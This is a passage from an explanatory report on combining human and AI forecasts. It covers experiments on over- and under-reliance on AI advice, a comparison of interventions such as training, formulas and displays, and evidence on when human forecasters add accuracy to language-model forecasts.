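In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people chose the missing picture in a grid of abstract shapes. Those without AI got 24.6% right, while those with an AI that was right 60% of the time got between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on the display.

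People who read a language model's explanation corrected the fewest of the AI's mistakes (16%), and people who saw a probability for each possible answer corrected the most (38%). Even if this difference isn't due to chance, the display may not have caused it, because the explanations and probabilities came from different AI systems and the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each display.

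The researchers then applied a simple rule to the answers of the people who had seen probabilities. The rule used the AI's top answer if it was more than 10 percentage points ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. Per 100 puzzles, the rule gained about 11.5 correct answers where people had wrongly rejected the AI's answer, and lost 2.5 where they had corrected the AI's mistake. It greatly reduced under-reliance but slightly increased over-reliance. The rule still needs a test on new people because it reused the same 20 people's answers.

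On logic questions from the US law school admission test, people did best with the explanations, getting 72.5% right and correcting 47.5% of the AI's mistakes. Those who saw probabilities got 47% right and corrected 35%. The AI alone was again right 60% of the time. It often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities were a poor warning of its mistakes. The researchers had also asked the AI to comment on every answer choice, which may have helped readers find the right one.

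Forecasters can't check an explanation against the rules of a puzzle, so neither result shows which display a programme should use. The programme should first check whether the machine's stated confidence is related to its accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues tried to identify the cases in which a language model beat the existing forecast. Given one case where the model did and one where it didn't, they could pick the first 68% of the time using past performance, but only 46 to 50% of the time using the models' stated confidence, which is no better than guessing.

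### Comparing the options

| Option | Cost | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short training | Half an hour or more per person | Can fall, but rises if the course mainly teaches suspicion | Can fall, but rises if the course mainly raises trust | The effect may fade or fail to carry over |
| Formula | Little per forecast, but needs a long record and upkeep | Falls if people discount the machine | Falls if people copy the machine and the formula uses their earlier forecasts | Facts that only a few people know |
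| Small adjustments only | One change to the page | Falls | Rises when the machine is badly wrong | Large corrections, even justified ones |
| Accuracy label | A record for the machine and each person | Falls for good machines | May rise for poor ones | Differences between questions |
| Explanations or probabilities | One change to the page, plus a test | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Reading time |

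A formula is hard to improve on for setting the average weight given to the machine's forecasts. In the earlier example of a forecaster who gave the machine a weight of 0.2 on every question, the best single weight would have removed about three-quarters of the avoidable squared error. Only the remaining quarter required distinguishing questions the machine forecasts well from those it forecasts badly, a skill that courses struggle to teach.

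### What a formula leaves to people

The first reply to the objection is that a formula needs a track record. To build one, a programme like SAGE would have spent much of its season waiting for 150 questions to close. SAGE also sometimes had only a few hours' notice of a new data source.

Combining forecasts is riskier without a track record. Byun and Wilder simulated a person who doesn't know how good a machine is and relies on it only as much as is certain to help. When the person's and the machine's errors had a correlation of 0.8, this cautious rule beat the person's own forecast only if the person was less accurate than the machine.

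A formula also can't adjust for a fact that only some people know. Suppose that on 14 November 2019, ten SAGE users had read that petrol in Nairobi would now cost Sh110.59, while the model still forecast Sh107.8. A formula that counts the model as eight people would give Sh109.35, although the ten users had the right price.

Finally, someone has to decide when the formula no longer applies. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues note in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* that people can be very good at spotting departures from past patterns, which is especially valuable when a sudden change makes a model's settings obsolete. People also see patterns that aren't there, so whoever can switch the formula off may do so too often or too rarely. That person needs the same skills as a forecaster who decides whether to trust a machine, but a programme may have to train only two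 or three such people instead of hundreds.

### When people still add accuracy to AI forecasts

If the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, a programme could leave people out. Whether it should depends on how much people's errors differ from the machines'. Xu and colleagues point out that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one who repeats what is already known. In the earlier example, one machine had a typical error of 8, and adding a second with highly correlated errors hardly reduced it. Adding a person instead, whose typical error is 12 but whose errors are unrelated to the machine's, lowers the combined error to 6.7.

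In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues found that many leading AI models made very similar forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Grok 4 improved combined forecasts more than most models did because its forecasts were less like the others'. People with their own sources could improve a combined forecast for the same reason, but people who start by asking a chatbot probably won't.

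Large, active groups of people also seem to add more than small ones. In Tiwari and colleagues' data, the total weight on the language models fell from 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the least participation to 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Stronger AI systems would deserve more weight, but the pattern may remain. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that the average forecast of a group of language models had about twice the Brier score of a human prediction market. It attributes the gap to traders reacting to one another and pooling scattered information, whereas the models answered separately. However, one specialised AI system seems to have beaten market prices since.

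Adding a person can also make a forecast worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, combining the best human with the best model did worse than the model alone. The comparison favours the model somewhat, because the researchers identified the best model after seeing the results, so part of its lead may have been luck.

How people work with the AI may matter as well. In a pilot, Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had small teams discuss live questions from the prediction market Polymarket, after which each person made a forecast. These are Brier scores with one square per question, multiplied by 100, so that always saying 50% scores 25:

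| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to confirm their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, far worse than the AI alone, so for most of them the programme would have done better to publish the AI's forecast instead. The nine who reasoned with the AI looked for events that could upset the forecast and left the data to the model. They beat each of the four models, but their lead over the models' average was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, and some of the nine may have been teammates, so the pilot can't show that teaching others to work this way would help.

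A programme can check whether its forecasters improve the combined forecast by running the formula on past questions with and without their forecasts. It should do this separately for questions on which they said they had information the machine lacked, because a gain there could disappear in the overall average.
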